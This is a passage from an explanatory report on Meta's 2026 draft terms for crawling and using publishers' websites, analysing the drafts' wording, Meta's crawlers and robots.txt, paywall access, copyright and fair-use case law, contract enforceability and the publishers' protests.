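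However, the ad terms also support Meta's claim that it had merely brought advertising language together, because they show that "train" had already appeared in its advertising contracts. Meta explained the edit by saying that it wanted to "clarify" that the crawling terms had only ever applied to ads and business products. It did not say that it was giving up training. If the terms were always limited in this way, "train" in the first draft meant training advertising and business systems, and Meta could say that "develop" and "improve" still covered the same work after the edit.

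The deletion of "train" from the old text, along with Meta's public statements, would therefore count against a claim that Meta could train its general chatbot on the scraped content. They would count much less against a claim that it could train a system that chooses ads. Some courts, however, will not consider earlier drafts if they find the final wording clear.

### Stone's explanation about products for sale

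Andy Stone's explanation of October 16 was more specific about the purpose: Meta wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites.

There is some evidence for this. Rijo notes that Meta was due to switch on in-app product browsing in existing ads on October 28, two days before the terms were to take effect. That feature needs accurate prices and stock information. The return visits and test credentials in the crawling permission also suit online shops. The phrase "maintain the integrity of" fits too, because a company that sends people to online shops has good reason to check that the shops are real.

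The use permission fits this explanation less well, because neither draft of it mentioned prices, stock or goods for sale. The first draft covered "any content" from the sites, and Meta does not need the right to do research with a newspaper's archive to report product prices. Training is easier to explain, because Meta could train a model to pick out prices from web pages or to match products with likely buyers. But that would justify training only on shop pages, and Meta could have limited the permission to product names, descriptions, pictures, prices and availability.

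Stone said the information would help Meta recommend content as well as ads, but the system that decides which posts and videos people see on Facebook or Instagram is not obviously an advertising or business product. Either the revised draft did not cover one of the two purposes Stone had given, or Meta understood "advertising and business products" to include the ordinary feed. If Meta meant the second, publishers had good reason to want a definition.

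Product information and journalism also overlap. Many newspapers publish reviews and buying guides. A guide to the best vacuum cleaners contains information about products for sale on other websites, but it is also an article that took someone weeks of testing to write. Meta could have collected it for the purpose Stone described.

Jason Kint, chief executive of Digital Content Next, a trade group for digital publishers, took the opposite view of the draft, writing that Meta was "looking to grant itself the rights to scrape websites across the open web". That describes the text's reach well, but it does not prove that Meta planned to go that far. Stone may have accurately described what the product team asked for, and the lawyers may then have written something much broader. Companies often draft terms broadly to avoid rewriting them for every new feature.

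If that is what happened, Meta could have fixed it on October 16 by putting Stone's explanation into the contract, since it was editing the sentence the same day he gave that explanation. News/Media Alliance later asked Meta to discuss the specific products and uses for which it wanted publishers' content. Heer was sarcastic about how much weight a tweet from Meta deserves beside the permissions in its contract, and a publisher's lawyer would probably share that doubt.

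### Four uses of one newspaper's website

The table uses the example of a newspaper with a Facebook page and a website that has an archive of articles and a small shop selling framed prints of old front pages. The newspaper has never bought an ad, so the older ad terms do not apply to it. The table assumes that the newspaper has validly agreed to the drafts and that Meta has already copied both the archive and the shop.

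| What Meta does with the copied pages | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the price of a print | Allowed | Allowed |
| Trains a model that ranks ads | Allowed | Arguable, but Meta has the better case |
| Builds a customer-service agent | Allowed | Allowed, though training the agent on the articles is arguable |
| Trains the general Meta AI model | Allowed on Grimmelmann's reading; arguable if the sentence's closing words limit the products | Arguable, but the newspaper has the better case |

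Neither version expressly forbade any of the four uses. The price check is the use Stone described, and it would have been uncontroversial under either version.

An ad-ranking model predicts how likely a person is to respond to a particular ad. Meta could train one partly on the text of web pages, so that the model learns, for example, that people who read about local history tend to buy old front pages. The model is plainly an advertising product. The only doubt under the revised draft is whether Meta could still train it after deleting the word "train". Meta would probably win that argument, because engineers improve a ranking model largely by retraining it.

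The customer-service agent answers messages on behalf of a business. If Meta built one for an estate agent, a buyer might ask it whether a certain street floods. It could find the newspaper's report on last winter's floods, summarise it and send the buyer the answer. Meta would not have trained anything on the report, so it would not have needed the word "train" in its terms. The newspaper would still have lost a reader to a product that Meta supplies to another local business.

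The newspaper's position is strongest on the general Meta AI model, because few people would describe a chatbot for the public as an advertising or business product. But AI companies commonly train one large model and then adapt it for several products. If Meta used the same model for its business agents and its public chatbot, it could say that it had trained the model on the archive to develop the agents. The chatbot would benefit too, because Meta can't readily separate what a model learned for one product from what it learned for another. The revised draft limited which products Meta could use the content for, but it had no rule for a model that Meta used in both permitted and excluded products.

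## Whether a website could still keep Meta's crawlers out

Throughout October, Meta told publishers they could keep using robots.txt, whatever happened to the terms. This matched the company's published rules for most, but not all, of its crawlers. The drafts of the terms contained no such rules.

### Meta's five named crawlers

Meta describes five crawlers in its documentation for website owners.

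| Crawler | What it collects | What Meta uses it for | Meta's position on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| facebookexternalhit | The title, description and thumbnail picture of a page that someone shares | Link previews on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger | May bypass the file for security or integrity checks |
| Meta-WebIndexer | Web pages | Improving Meta AI's search results | Owners can use the file to block it |
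| Meta-ExternalAds | Web pages | Improving advertising and other business products, among other uses | Owners can use the file to block it |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Web pages, in bulk | Training foundation models (the large general models behind many AI products) or indexing content to improve products, among other uses | Owners can use the file to block it |
| Meta-ExternalFetcher | Individual pages, at a user's request | Product functions such as evaluating and improving AI agents | May bypass the file |

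The list covers only Meta's "most common" crawlers, so there may be others. Each listed crawler sends a name with its requests, such as "meta-externalads/1.1". But any program can send any name, and Meta advises sites that want to admit its preview crawler to identify it by its IP addresses, which are harder to fake.

The exemption for Meta-ExternalFetcher matters most here. In a 2024 version of the page, Meta described the crawler as fetching individual links for users "to support specific product functions". By Meta's update of May 21, 2026, the description also covered evaluating and improving AI agents, including helping them navigate websites. The exemption is easy to defend when a user has asked for a particular page, since an ordinary browser doesn't check robots.txt either, but harder to defend if Meta also uses the visits to improve its agents. The current wording does not make clear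 whether a user has to start every visit.

### A robots.txt file that blocks AI collection and admits the ads crawler

Suppose the regional newspaper wants to keep its articles out of Meta's AI products but still wants to advertise on Facebook. It could publish this file:

```
User-agent: meta-externalagent
Disallow: /

User-agent: meta-webindexer
Disallow: /

User-agent: meta-externalfetcher
Disallow: /

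User-agent: meta-externalads
Allow: /

User-agent: facebookexternalhit
Allow: /
```

Each "User-agent" line names a crawler. "Disallow: /" is a request to stay off the whole site, and "Allow: /" permits the crawler to visit all of it. A crawler that the file doesn't mention may go anywhere, so the last two entries are unnecessary here unless the newspaper adds a general ban on all other crawlers. The example in Meta's documentation would not suit the newspaper, because it blocks Meta-ExternalAgent only from a directory called "private".

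If a newspaper blocks Meta-ExternalAgent in its robots.txt file, the crawler should read the file and leave without opening the blocked articles. PPC Land groups the crawler with OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot as bulk collectors that should obey such rules, and notes that Meta claims no exemption for it. But Meta's crawlers may keep a copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, so the crawler could go on collecting articles for a day after the newspaper blocks it. Blocking the crawler also doesn't affect articles that Meta has already copied.

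Meta-WebIndexer should also stop crawling the newspaper's site, but Meta says that allowing this crawler helps it cite and link to a site in Meta AI's answers. If the newspaper blocks it, a reader who asks Meta AI about the hospital might get a link to a rival's story instead.

Even if a site's robots.txt file blocks Meta-ExternalFetcher, Meta reserves the right to use it to fetch an article when a user pastes the link into Meta AI and asks for a summary. Copying an archive this way would be slow because pages are fetched one at a time, but a big investigation would probably be fetched because many people would ask about it.

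The file allows Meta-ExternalAds to crawl the whole site, so that crawler can copy the hospital story as well as the subscription page. The file also allows facebookexternalhit. If the newspaper blocked facebookexternalhit, its links would probably appear on Facebook without a preview, and Meta might still visit the site to check for malware.

By Meta's own account, then, the newspaper can count on the file to stop two of the three crawlers it tries to block.

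### Meta's assurances and the text of the drafts

Meta's assurances about robots.txt became slightly weaker over the month. In Meta's first email to Nieman Lab, which Bot Mutiny quotes, a spokesperson wrote that content owners could "still manage how their content is accessed" with the file. After the edit, Daniel Roberts told The Verge that owners could use it "to signal their preferences". *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta told Reuters much the same on October 23. Signalling preferences suggests less control than managing access, because a company can ignore the signal.

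This probably wasn't a retreat, because in May, months before the dispute, Meta's documentation already described robots.txt as a way for website owners to "indicate their preferences." That description is accurate, since compliance with robots.txt is voluntary.

The spokesperson's other assurance, that Meta had no plans to use the terms as a legal basis for ignoring robots.txt, also fits the documentation. Meta already lets two of its crawlers bypass the file in some cases, but it justifies this by the user's request or the need for security checks, not by a contract with the site's owner.

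None of this was in the drafts. Rijo found that the preview text did not mention robots.txt. News/Media Alliance complained to Mark Zuckerberg about the same omission, and added that the terms did not promise to limit scraping to "identified bots".

That second complaint matters because a file like the newspaper's lists crawlers by name. If Meta hired a contractor, as the drafts allowed, the newspaper couldn't list the contractor's crawler without knowing its name. It could add a general ban, which would cover unfamiliar crawlers that obeyed it. But the crawling permission didn't require Meta's software to identify itself.

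Nothing in Meta's statements suggests that it intended to send unnamed crawlers to news sites. But if it meant to go on as before, it could have written its existing rules, including the exceptions, into the contract without changing what its crawlers did. News/Media Alliance made a similar request, asking Meta to discuss which crawlers, fetchers and other bots it would use and how it would ensure that they respected publishers' robots.txt files, registration walls and paywalls.

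News organisations also wondered whether Meta's position would change if courts ruled that AI training was fair use, according to the Ars Technica article that Slashdot excerpts. Meta could then have cited the terms as permission that overrode a site's robots.txt file. Meta's published crawler rules give little protection against that, because Meta can rewrite the page at any time, as it did with the description of Meta-ExternalFetcher.

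### The difficulty with the ads crawler

In a letter to Zuckerberg, News/Media Alliance said blocking was "not a practical option" because publishers generally have to allow Meta's ads crawler for their advertising to work. It didn't name the crawler, which is presumably Meta-ExternalAds, although an ad that links to an article may also need the preview crawler. Meta's documentation doesn't cover what happens to a site's ads if the site blocks either crawler.

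The complaint is still plausible, because an advertising company needs to know where its ads lead. Pachal (2026) suspects in *Meta's scraping fight shows nobody has set the rules for AI agents* that the whole clause grew out of a similar need, since an AI tool that builds ads for a business presumably has to read that business's website.

Meta's documentation lists separate purposes for each crawler, so a newspaper can allow crawling for advertising and refuse it for AI training. But the drafts' permission to use content applied regardless of which crawler had collected it. Under the first draft, Meta could have kept Meta-ExternalAgent off the newspaper's site, as the newspaper had asked, and still trained Meta AI on articles that Meta-ExternalAds had copied.

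The revised draft narrowed this considerably. Its phrase "advertising and business products" closely matches the documented purpose of Meta-ExternalAds, which is some evidence for Meta's claim that it had its ads crawler in mind all along. The match also means that the crawler best suited to collecting content for every use the revised draft allowed was the one advertisers had the most reason not to block.

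A newspaper could reduce the problem by setting different robots.txt rules for different parts of its site. If it advertises only its subscription offer, it could admit Meta-ExternalAds to the subscription page and ask it to avoid the rest. That wouldn't help much if the newspaper pays to promote its journalism, because those ads lead to articles. It could still protect the archive by admitting the crawler only to the promoted stories, but it would have to update the file for every campaign. Meta's advertising system also might not work properly with such a file.

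A newspaper that buys no ads hardly has this problem, because it could block Meta-ExternalAds with no obvious downside. Advertisers still have it even though Meta paused the update, because the older ad terms already let Meta crawl their sites.

Angela Mills Wade, executive director of the European Publishers Council, told Reuters, in remarks Rijo quotes, that uses beyond those "necessary to provide the specific service requested" should require separate permission. Under that rule, Meta could read a subscription page to run the ad for it, but would need permission to use an article to develop a customer-service agent. Robots.txt can't set that condition because it only specifies which parts of a site crawlers may visit.

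### Test credentials, registration walls and paywalls

Registration walls and paywalls protect articles better than robots.txt does, but the drafts' provision on test credentials might have let Meta past them. Pachal doubts that Meta was trying to settle the legal fight over AI and news through a terms update, but still counts this provision among the wording that is "tough to explain away".

Registration walls would have been easy to pass. Many newspapers give an account to anyone with an email address, so Meta could have signed up and let a crawler log in. The account would look like any other reader's to the newspaper unless the crawler identified itself. The newspaper could still use its robots.txt file to ask crawlers to avoid the registered pages, but that would help only if the crawler checked the file.

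An account alone is usually not enough to get past a paywall, and the phrase "create test credentials" does not obviously include a right to read without paying. But some newspapers offer free trials, and others use a metered paywall, which gives each reader a few free articles a month. Someone with enough accounts could read many articles behind a metered paywall. The drafts did not address any of this.

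A week after Meta declined to tell Nieman Lab whether the credentials would get it past paywalls, News/Media Alliance wrote that the company still had not said. The refusal doesn't show that Meta planned to use them that way, since a company may have mundane reasons for not answering a reporter. But if Meta wanted only product information, as Andy Stone was saying at the time, it could easily have answered "no", because shops don't normally put their prices behind paywalls.

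Meta never gained this permission under the Commercial Terms because the drafts never took effect. Bot Mutiny noted on October 18 that the reports it had reviewed did not show what content, if any, Meta had collected from publishers' sites under the new language.

### How many publishers block crawlers, and whether crawlers comply

Figures for Meta's crawlers are scarce. Fortune (2024) reported in August 2024, about a month after Meta-ExternalAgent appeared, that only 2% of the world's most popular websites were blocking it, compared with nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPTBot. The data came from the bot-tracking service Dark Visitors. Much of the gap probably arose because Meta's crawler was new, since a site that had blocked every AI crawler by name in June 2024 would still have let Meta's in a month later.

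That number is now badly out of date. Mean CEO gives a more recent figure, 19% of "top websites", but Mean CEO is a startup blog and its figure does not separate news sites from the rest. Comparing the two numbers is therefore not a reliable way to measure a trend.

*The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) has better data on news sites, though not on Meta. Known Agents, a company that analyses bot traffic, examined the robots.txt files of 1,000 leading English-language publishers. About 2%, including Reuters and The Register, disallowed all bots by default and admitted only those on a list. Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, and most of the publishers restricted only a fraction of them.

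Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, switched to this approach in May 2026. The newspaper's list permits more than 60 bots, including search engine crawlers and three scrapers run by OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with the newspaper's parent company. Nolly Evans, the chief development officer of Dow Jones, told Nieman Lab that the company uses the policy to tell others they "must negotiate and partner directly with us". Under Meta's drafts, a publisher that used its robots.txt file to ask for negotiations would still have granted Meta permission through its Facebook page.

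A default ban covers crawlers with new or unfamiliar names, but it still works only if they obey it. Some publishers go further and have their servers refuse requests from bots. Deck reports that People Inc., a magazine publisher, began doing this by default at the start of 2026 and went from blocking 2,000 bots to more than 30,000. A server that recognised Meta-ExternalFetcher could refuse its requests, regardless of any exemption from robots.txt that Meta claims.

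Known Agents' survey counts what publishers ask of crawlers, so it can't show how often crawlers comply. Deck gives the example of Perplexity, an AI search company that used "stealth crawlers" to get around robots.txt files unnoticed. This shows that robots.txt can fail, but it is not evidence about Meta.

A newspaper can partly check Meta's compliance for itself. Its server logs every request, with the name and IP address of the program that made it. If Meta-ExternalAgent were still opening articles two days after the newspaper had blocked it, and the requests came from Meta's addresses, Meta would be breaking its own published rules. The log would be much less useful for detecting a contractor's crawler under another name, or a test account that looked like an ordinary reader.

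## What the permission would be worth in court

The drafts never took effect, so no American judge has interpreted them. The Associated Press had found no American lawsuit over them by November 2. Their value in court would have depended on general copyright and contract law.

Suppose the drafts had taken effect with the word "train" still in them. The regional newspaper finds from its server logs that Meta has copied 5,000 of its articles, and it sues for copyright infringement.

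### How a licence would help Meta

The newspaper would have to show that it owns the articles and that Meta copied them. It would also need to have registered them with the US Copyright Office, because an American owner generally can't sue over an unregistered work. A small newspaper may never have registered its articles, in which case its lawsuit would fail before the court considered whether Meta had permission.

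If the newspaper got past that stage, Meta's main defence without a licence would be fair use, which Meta would have to prove. Both sides would argue over what the model did with the articles and whether it reduced the newspaper's readership or income. This dispute can take years, and Meta might lose.

A licence would give Meta a much simpler defence. Copyright owners can't sue for infringement over copying they have permitted. Meta would show the judge the Commercial Terms and evidence that the newspaper had kept posting on its Facebook page after October 30. If the agreement was valid and covered the copying, the judge would not need to decide whether training is fair use. On the day of Nieman Lab's first report, Heer described the terms as a way to insulate Meta from mixed results in the courts.

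The newspaper would object that its robots.txt file disallowed Meta-ExternalAgent. Meta could reply that the newspaper had agreed to the crawling by contract, and could refuse under that contract only by no longer using Meta's products for business. Robots.txt also has little legal force of its own. When the publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign and rejected the claim that ignoring it was like breaking a technical lock.

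Meta's public statements might help the newspaper more than the file would. Meta told publishers throughout October that they could still use robots.txt, and a publisher that relied on this could ask the judge to hold Meta to it. But Meta promised very little when it later said that owners could "signal their preferences".

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989) that a copyright licence is assumed to prohibit any use it doesn't authorise. Its rulings bind federal courts in California, where Meta is based. Under the revised draft, Meta would therefore have had to show that a verb such as "develop", which legal experts thought broad, covered its training, and that the model was for an advertising or business product. If it failed to show either, it would again have had to argue fair use.

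### Fair use and AI training in late 2026

Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) describes fair use as a key defence for AI companies, including Meta. Judges weigh four factors set out in the Copyright Act:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the original work, with more protection for creative writing than for plain facts
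- how much of the work the user copied
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

No single factor automatically decides whether a use is fair. In AI cases, the arguments are mostly about the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. A use that serves a different purpose from the original counts as "transformative", which favours fair use. AI companies say a model learns from articles to produce something new. Publishers answer that what it produces competes with the articles.

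Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other in June 2025 on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic had trained its Claude models on books, including some it had bought and scanned, and had also downloaded millions from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, calling it exceedingly transformative, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library out of pirated copies.

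Anthropic later settled the authors' claims for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026 and describes it as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That description is misleading, because Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on the training and the remaining claims were about the pirated copies.

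Press reports on the terms mentioned Meta's 2025 victory in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued the company for training its Llama models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training, mainly because the authors had brought so little evidence of harm to their market. He wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with writing that competes with the originals. The ruling covered only those thirteen authors, so a newspaper with better evidence could still win.

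Both judges rejected the authors' argument that the companies had deprived them of licence fees by training on their work for free. That argument matters a great deal to news publishers. Chhabria thought it was circular, because an author loses a fee only if the law already entitles the author to charge one.

Judge Stephanos Bibas had taken the opposite view in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* in February 2025. Ross, a startup, had built its own legal search tool using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of points of law in a judgment, in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence, partly because of the harm to a potential market for AI training data.

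The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the result on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. According to Mills, the court held that training is not fair use where a licensing market for the material exists or is emerging. If that is the rule, Meta would find it very hard to claim fair use for training on news, because it buys news licences itself.

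Mills's summary probably makes the decision sound broader than it is. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* reports that the judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" and stresses that Ross had trained a competing research platform. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026), a Bloomberg Law article from before the ruling, lists other differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Ross's system did not generate text, and it used legal summaries that involved relatively little creativity.

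Some of these differences would help a newspaper. An investigation into a hospital takes more creative work than a headnote, so the second factor would favour the newspaper more strongly. Competition is harder to judge, because a general chatbot does not replace a newspaper in the way Ross hoped to replace Westlaw, but comes fairly close when it answers questions about this morning's news.

People on both sides of the copyright debate thought the ruling was important. The rights holders' view is in the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, which appeared on the site of the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents them. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the court had done fair use a disservice. It objected to the court's handling of merger, the rule that copyright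 doesn't protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. This objection is much less relevant to news articles, since two reporters can write up the same council meeting quite differently.

In April, the same appeals court had pleased AI companies by letting UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes, keep publishing technical standards for the time being, because its fair use defense was likely to succeed. UpCodes had copied the standards word for word. The law firm Sterne Kessler explains that the standards body lost because it failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market, and that Thomson Reuters seemed better placed to prove this. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, saw a possible path to victory for AI companies but warned that the precedent might be hard to apply to them.

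For the regional newspaper, then, fair use would depend largely on evidence of lost readers and fees, and on where it sued. A judge in California can follow the Third Circuit but doesn't have to. The case between news organisations and OpenAI, which is closer to the newspaper's situation than any of these, was still going on in mid-October, according to the Ars Technica article excerpted on Slashdot.

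Meta would benefit most from a licence if it had gone behind a registration wall. Alsup's ruling shows that a company can win on training and still be liable for how it got its copies. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, claiming it had circumvented technological protection. If Meta had signed up to the newspaper's site under a made-up name, it would have wanted to show the judge a contract that allowed "test credentials".

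### Whether a newspaper agrees by continuing to post

American judges generally ask whether the customer had reasonable notice of online terms and did something that clearly showed agreement to them. Clicking a button marked "I agree" usually meets both requirements, but a link to the terms at the bottom of a page often isn't enough for either. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to bind a shopper to terms behind such a link, even though the link was close to the buttons he had to click.

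In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the same court held that a customer had no obligation to keep checking a telephone company's website for changes to his contract. The company had posted new terms there without telling him.

Meta did better than that by putting a notice in Meta Business Suite four weeks before the date. The notice would probably have been enough against a publisher whose staff read it. It would have been weaker evidence against a firm whose Facebook page was controlled by a former marketing agency, which Heaton says is common. Meta could answer that a business is responsible for whoever it lets run its account.

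The publishers that protested most loudly would have found it hardest to deny that they had notice of the terms. News/Media Alliance quoted the terms at length in its letter, then declared that its members did not consent. That declaration might not have protected them under *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a ruling from the federal appeals court in New York. Verio had collected data from Register.com's servers every day, knowing that Register.com attached conditions to the data's use, but said it had never agreed to them. The court held that a company can't keep taking a benefit while rejecting the terms it knows are attached.

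A publisher would say its case was different because it had told Meta in writing that it refused, and had built its Facebook audience over years under other terms. That's a reasonable distinction, though a judge could still ask why the publisher kept posting.

A business that has accepted a contract can still ask a judge to strike out part of it. California courts have two doctrines for standard contracts that the weaker party can't negotiate. Under *Graham v. Scissor-Tail* (1981), they won't enforce a term that falls outside the weaker party's reasonable expectations. They can also refuse to enforce an "unconscionable" term, which usually means the bargaining was oppressive and the term is badly one-sided.

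The regional newspaper would have an argument under both. A business that opens a Facebook page expects rules about ads, payments and prohibited goods. It would hardly expect to license its whole archive, and it had no chance to bargain. Matt Topic raised the same problem when he called the clause a remarkable provision to bury in terms of service.

Meta would reply that the newspaper gets Facebook's audience in return, and that nobody has to have a page. Judges are also less protective of companies than of consumers. Nieman Lab's report circulated in newsrooms across the country, which made it harder for an editor to argue that the clause was unexpected. The bargaining would still have been one-sided, and competition authorities in Europe took up that part of the dispute under their own laws.

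Topic's advice to assume the clause was enforceable therefore looks sensible for a large publisher with its own lawyers. Meta would have had more trouble enforcing the clause against a village newspaper whose volunteer editor had never seen the notice.

### How a judge would read the vague parts

Even if the agreement was binding, the newspaper could dispute its meaning and ask the court to interpret unclear wording against Meta, which wrote it. California's Civil Code applies this rule when other methods of interpretation leave a contract's meaning uncertain.

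A judge would use this rule only as a last resort, if the ordinary meaning of the words and the rest of the contract still left two sensible readings. The newspaper could use it to argue that "associated with your products or services" means the subscription page and not the journalism, and make a similar argument about "advertising and business products" in the revised draft. The rule would help little with "any content", which is extremely broad but not ambiguous.

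Meta has lost a scraping case over the wording of its terms. It sued Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, for scraping public pages on Facebook and Instagram. Zyte, which is also in the scraping business, explains that the court found Meta's terms applied only to someone using a logged-in account to scrape. Bright Data had collected public data without using one, so it had not broken the contract.

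A newspaper's lawyer could cite this case to argue that if a contract about using Facebook doesn't govern what Bright Data does while logged out, it shouldn't govern what a newspaper publishes on its own website. The comparison is limited, because the older terms didn't clearly cover logged-out scraping, whereas the October drafts expressly covered websites outside Facebook. Still, the case shows that a judge may hold Meta to the wording of its terms.

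### Wire stories, freelance work and readers' comments

The newspaper normally owns the articles its staff write as part of their jobs, but much of the rest of the site belongs to other people.

A newspaper can't give Meta permission to copy a news agency's stories unless its contract with the agency lets it license them to others. The agency's rights are the same whether or not the newspaper realised it was claiming to give that permission.

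Publishers and freelancers had a very similar dispute a generation ago. *The New York Times* and other publishers had licensed back issues to electronic databases, including articles by freelancers who had never agreed to it. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the publishers and the databases had infringed the freelancers' copyright. Publishers have since rewritten many freelance contracts to cover electronic uses. Whether a contract also covers AI training depends on its wording, and an archive can contain articles written under decades of different contracts.

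Readers' comments are even harder to clear. *Web Scraping for Me, But Not for Thee*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's law blog, points out that social media users usually hold the copyright in what they post, while the platform has only a licence under its terms of use. The same is generally true of comments on newspaper articles, so the newspaper would have to check whether its own terms let it pass them on to Meta. It probably got its rights from readers through those terms, much as Meta wanted to get its rights from the newspaper through Meta's terms.

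Meta's licence would therefore have had gaps throughout the site. A crawler can't easily distinguish a staff reporter's story from an agency story, and Meta's honest belief that it had permission would not stop the agency from suing. Meta would have had to rely on fair use for the unlicensed material.

### What the indemnity could have cost

According to News/Media Alliance, Section 6a of the draft moved this risk onto publishers by requiring them to indemnify Meta (cover its losses) if third parties made claims over the use of publishers' content on Meta's products. The Alliance also complained that publishers would have to give an "impossible warranty", presumably a guarantee that they had the rights to everything they were licensing.

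Suppose Meta copied 200 agency photographs from the newspaper's site and the agency sued Meta. If the agency had registered the photographs in time, it could ask for statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss. These normally run from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The ordinary range for 200 photographs would be $150,000 to $6 million. Under the indemnity, Meta could require the newspaper to pay those damages, and probably Meta's legal costs too. The newspaper might have to pay those costs even if Meta won the case on fair use.

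That would ruin many local newspapers, but the indemnity may not have extended that far. The Alliance's letter doesn't quote section 6a, and elsewhere it conflates the content publishers post on Facebook with the content Meta scrapes from their sites. An indemnity for content used "on" Meta's products most naturally covers a photograph that the newspaper has posted without permission. Such a term is common, and it is fair because the newspaper chose to post the picture.

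Making the newspaper pay for pictures that Meta had chosen to collect would be much less fair, and a judge would probably want clear wording before doing so. The newspaper could also use the drafting rule and the unconscionability argument here, but it would be taking a large risk to keep a Facebook page.

### Whether asking for permission concedes that Meta needs it

Maria Pallante, president of the Association of American Publishers, which represents book, journal and education publishers, argued in *Publishers Demand That Meta Drop Onerous New Terms of Service* (2026) that by proposing the terms Meta was "implicitly acknowledging that permission is required" to develop its products with creative works. On this argument, Meta would have no reason to ask for permission if it believed that training was fair use.

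Meta could reply that a company may think it is in the right and still want a licence in case a judge disagrees, much as people settle weak lawsuits against them. Meta does not seem to have made this argument publicly.

The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had asked to use Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody. The publisher refused, and the group released the parody anyway. The publisher argued that the request counted against fair use. The Court disagreed, saying that the group may simply have been trying in good faith to avoid a lawsuit, and that a fair use needs no permission.

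Pallante's point is weak as a legal admission but has more force as evidence about the market. If a court accepts that lost licence fees count as harm, a publisher needs to show that companies pay for this kind of material. Meta's paid deals with publishers are good evidence of that. A free licence buried in standard terms is poorer evidence, and Meta might even have cited it as a sign that thousands of publishers were willing to give their content away.

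### The money at stake

Meta was already paying for news. Winsome Marketing's *Meta Pays News Publishers for AI Training Data* lists Reuters, *USA Today*, *People*, CNN, Fox News, *The Daily Caller*, the *Washington Examiner* and *Le Monde* among the publishers in deals Meta announced in December 2025. Despite the headline, the announcement was about letting Meta AI give up-to-date answers with links to the publishers' articles. This is different from training, though a company might buy rights to both together.

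The News Corp agreement of March 2026 does include training and could bring in $150 million over three years. Other AI companies have made comparable deals. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 it reported that Amazon would pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year.

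Publishers with deals like these also use Facebook, so the Commercial Terms would have bound them too. News/Media Alliance complained that Meta had not confirmed the new terms would leave existing agreements in place. A judge would normally give a negotiated contract priority over standard terms, so Meta probably could not have stopped paying News Corp in November. When the contract came up for renewal, though, Meta could have argued that the standard terms already gave it what it was paying for.

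Publishers would still have had some bargaining power. A paid deal can include articles behind a paywall, a reliable feed and a promise not to sue. A large publisher could also threaten to leave Facebook or to test the terms in court. A regional newspaper that had never had an offer from Meta would have had less to bargain with, and might have given away its archive before learning whether anyone would pay for it.

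The Alliance's much larger figure, $1.9 billion a year, covers news on Facebook and leaves out AI. *Paying for News*, the working paper behind it, treats Facebook and news publishers as partners who create value together. It estimates how much of Facebook's American advertising revenue comes from the time people spend with news there and assigns publishers half, as an even bargain might. This implies that news brought Facebook about $3.8 billion a year.

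Both steps can be disputed. Meta has said that news makes up less than 3% of what people see in their Facebook feeds, and it thinks publishers gain more from the arrangement than it does. The even split assumes that equal shares are fair, and no court has found that Meta owes this money.

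## How the terms were postponed and then paused

Meta deleted "train" on October 16, but this did little to calm publishers. Within days they asked Meta to withdraw the whole contract and asked governments to step in if it refused. By October 21, according to the chronology in Tameez, British politicians and German publishers had called on regulators to pause the terms before they took effect on October 30. Over the next two weeks Meta made three concessions, but only on the timing and on whom it would consult.

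### The News/Media Alliance letter

In its open letter of October 22, News/Media Alliance demanded that Meta withdraw the terms before October 30 and discuss any future version with publishers. The group's members account for nearly 90% of American daily newspaper circulation. It wanted the discussions to cover four things:

- which Meta products would use the scraped content, and for what
- how publishers could opt in to scraping separately from getting access to Meta's business products
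- which crawlers, fetchers and other bots Meta would use
- how Meta would make sure that it respected robots.txt files, registration walls and paywalls

The second request would have changed the most because it would have let a newspaper refuse the scraping and keep its Facebook page. The vague wording elsewhere would then have applied only to publishers that chose to accept it, and Meta would probably have had to offer them something in return. Meta could have met the first and third requests in full without giving publishers a way to refuse.

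The Alliance also argued that if the update was "not about scraping news sites", as Meta's Andy Stone had said, Meta should have no objection to putting such commitments into the terms.

The letter asked for a public response by October 26.

### Three more weeks, with the same wording

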